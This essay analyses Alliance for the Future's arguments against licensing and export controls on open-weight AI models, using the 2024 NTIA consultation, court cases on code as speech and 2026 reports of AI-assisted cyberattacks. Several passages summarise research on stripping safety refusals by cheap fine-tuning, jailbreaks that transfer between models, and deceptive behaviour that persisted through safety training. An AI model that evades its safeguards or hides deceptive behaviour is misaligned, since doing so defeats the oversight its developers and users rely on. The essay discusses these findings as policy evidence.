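# Alliance for the Future's 2024 comment to NTIA on open-weight AI models

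## The federal consultation and the group that answered it

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public how the government should treat powerful AI models that anyone can download. One of the 332 written comments it received is credited to Alliance for the Future (AFTF), a Washington advocacy group launched that year to oppose restrictions on AI. The consultation was about whether developers should remain free to publish a model's weights, and much of the disagreement is about what happens once they do.

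### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The developer runs the model on a huge number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the objective. To answer a prompt, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of arithmetical steps, and turns the result back into text. The model's abilities are stored in the weights rather than written by hand, so anyone with a copy and the right software and hardware can run the model without involving its developer.

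Many developers keep their models' weights on their own servers. Customers use these closed models through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets software send inputs and receive outputs, without getting access to the weights. Other developers, including Meta, Google and Mistral, have published weights online, though not always those of their best models. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that closed the consultation, lists three consequences of publishing weights.

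Anybody can alter an open-weight model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning on text from a neglected language can make a model useful to speakers it served badly before. Fine-tuning on other data can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. NTIA cites work in which Gade and colleagues removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200, with its performance intact. NTIA puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at around $100 million. These figures are for different models, so the ratio between them means little, but altering a model is plainly far cheaper than building one, and NTIA expected the gap to widen.

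Users also get around the safeguards on closed models with specially worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and researchers have removed protections from GPT-4 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. NTIA still judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall. The comparison matters because many commenters asked the agency to consider marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and existing technology such as search engines already make possible.

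The developer also loses control of the model and can no longer see what people do with it. It cannot recall a copy or cut off a user. A platform such as Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, can take a file down, but people who already have the file can pass it on. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. NTIA quotes OpenAI's comment, which said that OpenAI and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were misusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running their own copies. OpenAI sells access to closed models and has an interest in making this point, but developers do lose the ability to monitor use when people run their own copies.

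Finally, users run the model on their own machines or rented ones, so a hospital or bank can process confidential records without sending them to the developer. Users with bad intentions get the same privacy. This privacy is more limited for very large models, because their users are more likely to rent capacity from commercial data centres, which can receive takedown requests.

Developers have many options between keeping a model fully closed and making it fully open. They can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages and watch for trouble at each stage. "Open source" is a less precise term. In its later writing, AFTF uses it for models whose weights, code and training mechanisms are all public. An open-weight release requires less, since the training data and code may stay private.

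### Executive Order 14110 and the request for comment

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. In section 4.6 he told the Commerce Department to consult the State Department and have NTIA seek public input on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The Secretary of Commerce was then to send the president a report on the models' risks and benefits, with policy recommendations. NTIA had done both by the time President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

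Under the order, a dual-use foundation model is an AI model that meets all of these conditions:

- It learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, a method in which the model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels.
- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters (for practical purposes, weights).
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
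- It shows, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities; and evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

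The words "easily modified" broaden this definition. A model still counts if its developer ships it with safeguards, such as refusals, meant to block the dangerous uses. That seems right for open weights, given how easily a downloader can remove the refusals.

The size floor has held up less well. NTIA observed in July 2024 that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although only the older model was large enough to meet the order's definition. Evo, a biological design model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, has about 7 billion parameters, so a rule that used that definition unchanged would have excluded both it and Llama 3 8B.

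NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February 2024, under docket number NTIA-2023-0009, and gave the public until 27 March to reply. The notice contained no draft rule. NTIA asked nine numbered questions, most with several parts, and said commenters could skip any and add their own. It also said it was interested in models outside the order's definition.

NTIA's notice listed the possible benefits of open-weight models before the risks, and it does not read like a case for restriction. The benefits were growth among firms and researchers with few resources, easier outside scrutiny of models, more competition, and tools for people resisting authoritarian regimes. The risks included fake intimate images, mass disinformation, and the shrinking amount of computing power a malicious user needs for fine-tuning.

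Several of the questions nonetheless concerned limits on release. In 7a, the most direct, NTIA asked what security, legal or other measures could "reliably prevent wide availability" of a model's weights or limit their end use. Question 7d covered what part the government should play in "supporting or restricting" availability, and 7e covered whether hosting services such as Hugging Face and GitHub should carry models that fail certain safety standards. In 7i the agency asked what procedures government or companies could use to decide how open a model should be. In 5d it asked whether there was any way to regain control of weights already in circulation, at what cost, and how reliably.

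Foreign access came up in four places:

| Question | What NTIA asked |
|---|---|
| 2e | What risks could follow from differences in access to these models between jurisdictions? |
| 3d | How can the spread of open-weight models support US national security, and how might it help or harm human rights in the United States and abroad? |
| 7g | What should the United States prioritise in working with other countries, and which countries matter most? |
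| 7j | Are there particular people or entities who should, or should not, have access to open-weight models? |

None of the nine questions mentions export controls, the rules that require permission to send listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. Question 7j comes closest, since a list of entities barred from access is one form an export control can take. Commenters could still argue about export controls, but they had to raise the subject themselves.

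In the Federal Register notice, "licenses" are the terms a developer attaches to its weights, such as a ban on certain uses. AFTF opposes licensing in a different sense, a rule that a developer or user must get the government's permission before building, releasing or obtaining a model.

By 5 April, NTIA (2024) had announced receiving more than 300 comments. In its July report, it gave the final count as 332 and recommended monitoring the risks, but did not recommend immediate restrictions.

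### Alliance for the Future

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) was a new group when the consultation opened. It describes itself on its *About Us* page as a coalition of entrepreneurs, technologists and policy experts who believe that AI "will transform our world for the better" and have joined forces "to oppose the escalating panic around AI." It is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt nonprofit that US law allows to lobby without the limits that apply to charities. Its donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes, and it does not have to publish their names.

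The page lists a board of three. Perry Metzger, the chairman, is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who runs an AI startup that has not made its work public. Guillaume Verdon founded and runs Extropic, an AI hardware company, and earlier founded TensorFlow Quantum, a software project. Jon Askonas teaches politics at the Catholic University of America and is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Brian Chau, a former machine learning engineer who writes a newsletter on AI, was executive director and has since left. The page lists no founder, but readers who replied to the group's launch manifesto congratulated Chau by name.

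Verdon is the link to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a loose, mostly online movement whose adherents want AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible and regard most attempts to slow it as harmful. His biography on AFTF's page lists him as one of the movement's founders, but the group's statement of purpose does not mention e/acc. The connection on record is therefore one of personnel, and AFTF does not necessarily share every view that e/acc's supporters have expressed.

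In the manifesto, Alliance for the Future says it exists to be the voice of "ordinary users, builders, and founders" and to inform lawmakers and the media about the benefits of AI. Near the end, it turns to the industry and offers terms "beneficial to the AI industry at large, not just to a few companies". Two of the three board members run AI companies, and looser rules could well help both. The group's arguments still deserve consideration, but "ordinary users" is a generous description of whom it speaks for. The group sees its opponents as well-funded activists and established firms that want regulation to keep competitors out.

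The manifesto also shows that AFTF regarded Executive Order 14110 as a threat before anyone had proposed a rule on open weights. In a passage on free speech, the group blames government policy for political bias in Google's AI products and says that Google's paper on its Gemini models cites the order "as motivating its content policies". But in the sentence AFTF quotes, Google says only that it selected external groups for their expertise in a range of areas, including areas outlined in the order, which is thin support for a claim about content policy.

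### The comment and the documents used in its place

The text of AFTF's comment to NTIA could not be obtained, so its date, signatory, length and requests are unconfirmed, as is whether it was filed at all. NTIA told commenters that it would generally post their submissions to Regulations.gov unchanged, so a copy should be in docket NTIA-2023-0009. The endnotes to NTIA's July report do not cite AFTF, but they cite only a fraction of the 332 comments, so the omission does not show that AFTF didn't file. The endnotes do cite the Alliance for Trust in AI, and the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a selection of notable comments, includes the AI Alliance. Both groups are unrelated to AFTF but easily mistaken for it.

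Two other documents supply AFTF's arguments. The first is the 2024 manifesto, written close to the time of the consultation. AFTF wrote it for the general public and ended it with an appeal for donations, so it is broad and short on detail. The second is Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), dated 14 March, which the group sent to the National Science Foundation and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy when the Trump administration was preparing an AI action plan. It is a formal submission with policy recommendations, and it directly addresses open-source models and export policy.

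It also came a year after NTIA's deadline, under a president who had already revoked the order, and AFTF based part of its argument on the recent success of Chinese open models such as Alibaba's Qwen and those from DeepSeek. Neither document shows whether the group made much the same points to NTIA in March 2024 or stressed others.

On 23 October 2025, Alliance for the Future (2025) made another submission, this time to the White House science office, on regulatory barriers to AI. The group asked for a single national framework and faster permits for data centres, and did not discuss open weights.

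## The case against licensing and limits on release

In its 2024 manifesto, Alliance for the Future makes four claims that bear on licences and release limits: AI is too general to license, the law should punish harmful acts and leave tools alone, licences protect established firms from competition, and open models save money and are easier to make safe. Its March 2025 submission repeats most of this with new examples. The claims are independent, and some are much stronger than others.

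The Center for AI Policy, another Washington advocacy group, took the opposite position. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) mainly recommends better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive, and measures to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. In a passage NTIA quotes, the group said open models were about a year and a half behind the best closed ones. A lag that long would give officials time to examine a dangerous ability in a closed model before anyone could publish an open equivalent.

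### A general method, but a specific file

AFTF calls AI "a process, not an object", meaning a set of statistical methods that turn information and energy into outputs such as images or emails. It considers AI more like mathematics or a programming language than like oil or shovels. AFTF expects virtually every company to use these methods within decades. It therefore argues that a government that licensed AI would have to send officials into each company to supervise its downloads, formulas and emails, which it calls "completely infeasible".

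This objection seems right about licensing AI in general, but the NTIA consultation was about the narrower question of publishing model weights. Weights are a file, and publishing them is a single act by a single developer. A rule about that act would not require inspecting people who use AI to write emails. AFTF says in its manifesto that AI ranges from simple methods one engineer could write in a night to billion-dollar models such as ChatGPT. A rule could be limited to the expensive end of that range, and the Center for AI Policy asked for restrictions only on "high-risk" models.

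Falling costs are a bigger problem for a narrow rule than AFTF's comparison with email. In an endnote, NTIA cites "Mosaic's Law", a rule of thumb from the former chief executive of the AI company Mosaic that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by three-quarters each year. If that held, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $390,000 four years later. A rule that first covered a handful of companies would then either cover thousands of firms and laboratories or miss models as capable as the ones that prompted it. NTIA thought that requirements could become impossible to enforce once a very large group of people could train such models, but it also saw a case for covering more models as smaller ones become more capable. A narrow rule is therefore feasible, but only if somebody keeps revising it, and it may not work for long against any particular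 ability.

### Punishing the act or controlling the tool

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) says in the manifesto that if a person uses the programming language C++ to hack or defraud someone, the courts punish that person and not every C++ programmer. It makes the same point about email and scams. In March 2025, AFTF added that society bans drunk driving but not cars, stabbing but not kitchen knives, and wire fraud but not telephones. It concluded that the law "should not penalize the development or distribution of AI systems themselves".

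This approach leaves harmless users alone, and much of the criminal law it needs already exists. But the car is an awkward example, because lawmakers regulate both the car and how people drive it. American states license drivers and register vehicles as well as punishing drunk driving, and federal safety standards apply to a car before anyone buys it.

Punishment after the fact also depends on finding the culprit, bringing that person to court, and having a useful remedy available. Open weights make the culprit harder to find, since the developer cannot see who is using a downloaded copy. Some culprits will be in countries that don't extradite hackers, and a court cannot undo a harm such as an epidemic.

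AFTF could reply that all of this is also true of C++. People who write malicious software hide their identities and work across borders, and nobody licenses compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. That is a good reply as long as the user supplies most of the skill. A compiler does not find a weakness in a bank's network or decide how to exploit it. If a model does both, its user needs much less ability to do the same damage, and the comparison with a programming language fails. How much a model adds changes with each generation. Withers, an analyst at the defence think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), wrote in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) that sophisticated offensive cyber capabilities had not yet appeared in AI models, partly because little of the relevant training data was public. On 1 December 2026 the UK government's cyber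 defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It was about frontier models, the most advanced ones, and not about open weights in particular.

AFTF also rejects making developers pay for harm that a careless release causes, a middle course between licensing developers and punishing only users. It argues that the car industry might never have developed if manufacturers had been liable for drunk drivers and bank robbers, and it suggests that federal law override state liability regimes for AI. Together, these positions would leave the victim of an untraceable attacker with no one to sue. A reader could accept all of AFTF's arguments against licences and still think this goes too far.

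Child sexual abuse imagery is a hard case for both sides. AFTF argues in the manifesto that such material should be illegal whatever technology the criminal uses. But criminal penalties had not prevented the abuse that Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, reported in a comment that NTIA quotes. Offenders were already using open models to sexualise innocent pictures of children, in part for extortion. A limit on only the most capable models is workable because it is narrow, but it wouldn't have prevented this either, and it would miss some of the best-documented harm. Stable Diffusion XL, which NTIA describes as the largest version of an image generator that people have used to make fake pornography, has about 3 billion parameters, far below the size floor in Executive Order 14110.

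Both sides also appeal to irreversibility. Withers calls the release of weights "effectively irreversible". AFTF says that a crackdown is very hard to undo once begun, and gives nuclear power as its example. It argues that broad rules written before anyone has real-world experience of the problems would slow research for no benefit. A bad licensing law is still easier to reverse than a release, because Congress can repeal the law, even if it takes decades, while downloaded weights can't be recalled. But a mistaken release matters less over time because, as Withers notes, better open models eventually supersede the old one. Waiting for evidence therefore seems reasonable for most models. The argument for acting early applies to the few whose misuse could do great damage before anyone could respond.

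### Attacks with open models in 2026

AFTF wrote both documents before there was much evidence of large-scale misuse. By 2024 the security company CrowdStrike had reported criminals using Meta's Llama 2, and NTIA cited the case, but it was small. The evidence from late 2026 is more substantial.

On 24 November the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model carry out a series of hacking steps with little human help. Security teams originally developed these frameworks for red teaming, or attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The NCSC said that attacks had become faster, larger, more persistent and cheaper, largely because the frameworks were widely available "combined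 with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

Punishing misuse may not be enough. A national agency names open models as one reason attacks have become cheaper, and an attacker who runs such a model has no account for a provider to close. More attacks also mean more work for investigators who already struggle to identify attackers.

But AFTF could use much of the same finding. The "illegal API resellers" sell access to hosted models, so keeping weights private did not stop criminals from using those models. The NCSC did not say how many attacks involved open models and how many involved resold access, so there is no way to estimate how many attacks a limit on release would have stopped. An American limit would also not have affected weights published in other countries. The frameworks are a defensive tool that criminals have put to another use, much like the kitchen knives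 in AFTF's analogy.

The agency added that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new, and that the tools did not let attackers do anything they couldn't have done otherwise. Its annual review is consistent with that. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. So far, the evidence from Britain shows ordinary attacks in greater numbers, which mostly endanger organisations that neglect basic security. This is a real harm from cheap AI, and open models contribute to it, but it does not yet show that open weights have caused the kind of irreparable harm on which the argument for limiting release mainly relies.

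### Who would pay for a licence

In its manifesto, AFTF opposes all "regulatory capture", by which it means new agencies and licensing schemes that lock out competitors. AFTF says in its 2025 submission that Google, Microsoft and Amazon prospered because they did not need permission to innovate, and that some AI companies, which it does not name, now promote fears about safety to restrict competition.

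The comments that NTIA quotes do not show large firms united in support of restrictions. OpenAI stressed the value of being able to cut off attackers, while IBM praised open ecosystems for lowering barriers to entry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body whose members include several of the largest technology companies, took a position close to AFTF's. CCIA (2024) warned that without a clear line between dual-use and other models, open development would probably become impossible in the United States "for any but the best-funded AI developers". Motives are hard to establish, and a rule can protect incumbents whether or not they lobbied for it, so it is more useful to work out who would bear the cost.

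Suppose a ten-person company that makes software for veterinary clinics downloads an open model with 70 billion parameters and spends $5,000 fine-tuning it on clinical notes. The model's developer spent $100 million training it, about the figure NTIA gives for GPT-4. Suppose also that a licence costs $250,000 in tests, fees and lawyers. The figures for the small company and the licence are invented, but any realistic ones would be similarly lopsided.

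If only the original developer needs a licence, it pays 0.25% of its training budget and the veterinary company pays nothing. If everyone who modifies a covered model needs one, the licence costs the veterinary company 50 times as much as its fine-tuning, and the company presumably gives up. A rule that used the definition in Executive Order 14110 could easily cover the veterinary company. Its fine-tuned model still has 70 billion parameters, and if someone could easily modify the original to do something dangerous, they could probably do the same to the veterinary version.

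An exemption for cheap fine-tuning would cover the veterinary company, but it would also cover anyone who fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards, which is cheap too. This is a good reason for a regulator to concentrate on the original release, when the developer can afford the licence and the weights have not yet spread.

Even then the small company may lose. If the regulator refuses permission to publish a model, or the developer decides that an open release is not worth the trouble, the company cannot download it and has to rent a closed one. It then sends its clients' records to an outside provider and depends on that provider's prices and plans. Withers has these problems in mind when he counts self-hosting and freedom from lock-in among the benefits of open weights. Because the provider gains a customer, AFTF is right that a licence can favour established firms, even under a rule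 that small companies never have to comply with. The size of this effect depends on how many models the rule covers. If it covers only the few most dangerous, the veterinary company can use the next best open model with little loss.

Openness can also help incumbents. NTIA quotes Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who argued in 2021 that Google and Facebook may have strengthened their positions by giving away their machine-learning tools, because researchers and future employees learned to use them.

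### Shared costs and public scrutiny

AFTF argues that open models save money by avoiding duplicate training. According to the manifesto, training Llama 2 took tens of millions of dollars in hardware alone, and other people can adapt the model without paying to train it again. If ten firms each needed a model that cost $30 million to train, sharing one would save $270 million.

A closed model also avoids most of this duplication, since OpenAI's customers do not each train their own GPT-4. The further benefit of open weights goes to users poorly served by a closed service. Alliance for the Future's 2025 submission lists some of them: organisations that have strict privacy needs, must customise a model heavily, run it on mobile or isolated devices, or cannot afford the alternatives. That group is large, but the saving is smaller than the duplication argument suggests. Withers adds that the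 largest models are impractical to run or fine-tune on consumer hardware.

Someone also has to pay to train an open model in the first place. Withers expected the cost of a leading model to pass $1 billion within a few years. The French company Mistral had published the weights of its earlier flagship models but, as Withers noted, kept those of Mistral Large private, although no regulator required it to. AFTF seems to recognise the problem, because it asks for public money as well as freedom from rules. In 2025 it proposed that funders such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, support open models.

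AFTF bases its safety argument on open-source software. When anyone can read a program's code, more people can find its flaws, and AFTF says in its manifesto that public scrutiny likewise makes it "far easier" to fix security problems and unintended behaviour in AI. Others told NTIA much the same. The research organisation RAND wrote that "a wider set of eyes" makes it more likely that someone will notice vulnerabilities and biases the developer missed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) thought that responsibly developed open models were, on the whole, likely to be less susceptible to harm and misuse than models the public cannot audit.

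Withers doubts that the analogy goes very far. People can read source code, find the faulty line and change it, but a model's weights contain no line that corresponds to a particular behaviour. He considers it impractical to isolate specific bugs or backdoors (hidden behaviours that a chosen trigger sets off). Even when researchers have described a weakness well, they often have no simple way to remove it. NTIA cites an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained deceptive behaviour into language models and found that it persisted through safety training.

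Withers accepts that access to weights helps researchers study how a model works, and that it seems to have helped them discover especially strong adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Some of what they learn also applies to closed models. NTIA mentions a jailbreak for Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic can change their models for every customer at once because the models run on the companies' own servers. Meta can publish a corrected Llama, but it cannot alter the copies people already have.

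Software has this problem too, since many people are slow to install updates. But they usually have a reason to install them, because a flaw in their software exposes them to attack. A hospital whose model leaks patient records or gives biased advice also has a reason to update it. CISA described harms that the people deploying a model do not want as a separate class, and the open-source analogy works fairly well for those harms. It fails for deliberate misuse, because people who want a model's help writing malicious software have good reason to keep an old version that provides it.

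The best recent evidence that AI helps defenders comes from software. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever", according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open-source operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Horne also expected attackers to exploit old weaknesses on a scale "once unimaginable", though experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws found. AFTF correctly predicted in 2025 that AI would help defenders as well as criminals. But Linux developers were repairing source code, and Horne credited AI in general, so it is unclear from his figures how much of the work depended on open-weight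 models.

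## The case against export controls on open weights

Under an export control, a chipmaker can normally sell freely to a firm in Ohio but must ask permission to sell to one in Shenzhen. A public download page cannot reliably enforce this distinction, because anyone who downloads the weights in Ohio can send them to Shenzhen. To keep its weights from foreigners, a developer would have to withhold them or give them only to people it had vetted, and they would no longer be open. In practice, an export control on open weights would therefore restrict publication inside the United States too, much as a domestic licence would.

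### Published files in US export law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main US export controls on dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Under its rules, emailing a controlled file abroad is an export, and so is releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in California. Cremean (2026), in *AI Export Controls*, treats commercial AI as a dual-use technology that the government can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and treats the open-source nature of AI software as a complication.

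The regulations generally exclude technology and software that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on an open website is enough. A company may therefore need a licence to send a file to one laboratory in Lisbon but not to post the same file for the whole world. There are reasons for the exclusion, even if this result seems perverse. Controlling something already public achieves little, and requiring scientists to get permission before they publish raises constitutional problems.

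To control open weights, BIS would have to write an exception to this exclusion, as the government did for encryption software in the 1990s. During the NTIA consultation, civil society groups asked for a chance to comment if BIS ever proposed export controls on AI models. In their joint letter, published by the Open Source Initiative (2024), they said such controls could have "significant drawbacks for economic growth, democratic values, and people's safety".

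### AFTF's security argument

AFTF has made two arguments that bear on export controls, one in its 2024 manifesto and one in its March 2025 submission. The text of its NTIA filing is unavailable, so neither argument can be attributed to that filing.

In the manifesto, Alliance for the Future (AFTF) says that national security depends on technological supremacy, and that America is never more than a decade from losing it. Civilian companies train engineers and develop production methods that the armed forces later use. Many technologies also have both civilian and military uses. For example, the transmitter in a phone differs little from the one in a remotely detonated bomb. AFTF says the United States won the Second World War and the Cold War by accelerating such technologies, "not restricting them", and concludes that limits on "dual-use" models will lead to American deaths.

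AFTF's history is selective. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret, and during the Cold War it coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc with its allies. The country accelerated technologies at home while restricting them abroad, as export controls are meant to do. AFTF has a better argument for open weights than for most technologies, because controlling them would also deprive American engineers of the models. But its claim about lives still needs several further steps. The Pentagon can buy access to closed models, so a limit on publishing would hurt the military less than a limit on development, and AFTF doesn't estimate how much military progress depends on open models.

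In 2025, Alliance for the Future argued that countries cut off from American suppliers "will inevitably opt to work with whoever lets them access advanced AI", including China. American firms would lose sales, and Chinese technology would become established and hard to replace. AFTF adds that models reflect the culture they come from, and that Chinese models answer politically sensitive questions in ways the Chinese Communist Party finds acceptable.

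AFTF wants export controls to be "finely tuned", not abolished, so that they target adversaries without damaging American interests. That standard is sensible for chips, and for closed models, whose developers can refuse a customer. It helps little with open weights, which are available to download in Portugal and China on the same terms. AFTF has to choose between letting adversaries have the weights and keeping them from allies too. Its warnings against restricting open models suggest that it would accept the first, but it never says so or discusses what an adversary would gain.

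### What rivals could gain from American weights

NTIA took up that question in its July 2024 report. Many American open models were then more advanced than most closed models from other countries, including the agency's "countries of concern." A developer in such a country could start from an American model and spend the money it saved on better products or more staff. It could also study the model's design. NTIA observed that leading laboratories had already copied Llama 2's architecture and training process and reached similar performance.

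The agency was also concerned about military uses, including target recognition, signal detection, combat simulation and drone swarms. Open models suit battlefield use because they are cheap and can run without an internet connection.

NTIA also thought that open weights could undercut US chip controls, which slow rivals by denying them the computing power to train advanced models. If the weights are published, a rival can download a trained model instead of training its own. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 140-gigabyte file that takes about 20 minutes to download over a one-gigabit connection. The rival would still need chips to serve the model to millions of users or to train a better one, so open weights would let it avoid only part of the controls' effect.

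The same report gives reasons to publish. If good American models are free, other countries have less reason to build their own industries or adopt Chinese models, and the United States has more say over global norms. NTIA named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as partners that actively support open models. It hoped that AI built on American weights would reflect democratic values, but conceded that this was "not a given". It also warned that restrictions could split the internet, since a country that banned open weights would have to block foreign websites hosting them.

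NTIA did not know how these effects balanced. It said the marginal risk that open models add to military and intelligence research was unknown, as was the amount of help that American open models give to rivals' programmes. The state-backed hackers in OpenAI's comment had used closed models when open ones were available, so adversaries do not necessarily depend on open weights. NTIA could plausibly explain how the harm could happen but had no measure of its size, which is a weak basis for a control that would also apply to every American developer.

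### The encryption cases and free speech

An export control that limits publication may also limit speech. AFTF's manifesto compares AI to speech in passing, but its free-speech passage is about political bias and cites no encryption case.

Other commenters raised the constitutional point. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, told NTIA that policy on open models must satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Chilson and Whitehair (2024) also made a First Amendment argument in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, written for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, drew a practical lesson from the encryption disputes, arguing that restrictions on open models would fail to reduce risk and would make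 American companies less competitive.

Those disputes produced two rulings on code as speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. The panel held that encryption source code, which programmers use to exchange ideas, is expressive, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before speaking) without adequate safeguards such as firm deadlines and prompt court review. The judges stressed that their holding was narrow and did not cover all software. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding precedent.

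Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export the textbook chapter containing the code on paper but needed a licence to export it electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate. The court sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules, noting that the government could regulate what code does if the rule served a substantial interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. By then the government had relaxed the rules to let people post encryption source code online. The decision did not settle whether the government may require a licence to publish code.

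Model weights are further from ordinary speech than either program. Bernstein wrote his source code for people as well as machines, but nobody can read billions of weights and follow an argument in them. Weights are closer to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and the *Bernstein* panel expressly declined to rule on object code. But researchers learn from weights by analyzing how models work internally, and they publish weights partly so that others can check their work. The Sixth Circuit observed that most people can't read a musical score either, though musicians use it to communicate.

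Even if a court accepted that weights are speech, it might still uphold controls on them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did. By the same reasoning, a court might well reject a licence requirement for every large open model but uphold one for a model that gave real help with biological weapons, provided the government had evidence and a fair procedure. The free-speech argument is therefore stronger against broad controls than against narrow ones.

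The practical lesson from encryption also applied less well to AI models in 2024. One graduate student could write a strong encryption program, so foreigners did not need American ones, but very few organisations could afford to train a leading AI model. An American control would be futile only if someone abroad published a comparable model.

### The AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration chose not to control open weights. In January 2025 BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, which set worldwide licence requirements for advanced chips and, for the first time, for model weights. The requirement for weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. BIS did not control published weights because it judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. It also exempted any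 closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a licence would protect little if a better model was free to download.

The AI diffusion rule gave close allies easier terms than other countries. *The Case for Undoing Biden's AI Diffusion*, published in From the New World, the newsletter that carried AFTF's manifesto, says the less favoured "Tier 2" included Portugal, Switzerland and Israel. It argues that the rule would surrender developing countries' AI infrastructure to China, but praises the exemption for open-source models. AFTF made a similar complaint about "sweeping restrictions" in March 2025, without naming the rule in that passage.

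On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department said, among other reasons, that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. AFTF had made a similar argument, although nothing shows that the group influenced the decision. The episode is less useful for testing the effects of controls on open weights, because the rule did not restrict them and was withdrawn before it could drive any country to a Chinese supplier.

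### Chinese models in American companies

Chinese open models spread anyway. They accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, and developers had built more than 200,000 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Downloads are a poor measure of commercial use, but a congressional investigation also found plenty of commercial use.

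The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on 20 November. They found that American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, easy to customise and performed nearly as well as the leading systems, and that no American open model could compete at the same price. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, which like Airbnb had paid Chinese developers nothing, estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

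AFTF warned in 2025 that the predominant open models might come from China, and it was largely right. But it blamed actual or threatened restrictions, and the United States never imposed an export control on open weights. American companies were free to publish competitive models but mostly kept their best ones closed. An export control would presumably have worsened the shortage of competitive American open models, but the shortage developed without one. This supports AFTF's request for public funding more than its case against controls.

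The chairmen accept much of AFTF's account of the problem but only some of its proposed solution. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, but also a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The bar restricts use, and in 2025 AFTF opposed restrictions on using open models in the United States as well as on releasing them.

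The report also weakens the 2024 case for export controls. NTIA had worried that rivals would build on superior American open models, but a Chinese laboratory has much less to gain from an American open model that is no better than its own. The chairmen say that much of China's apparent progress came from harvesting the outputs of American closed models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Export controls on open weights would not have stopped that harvesting.

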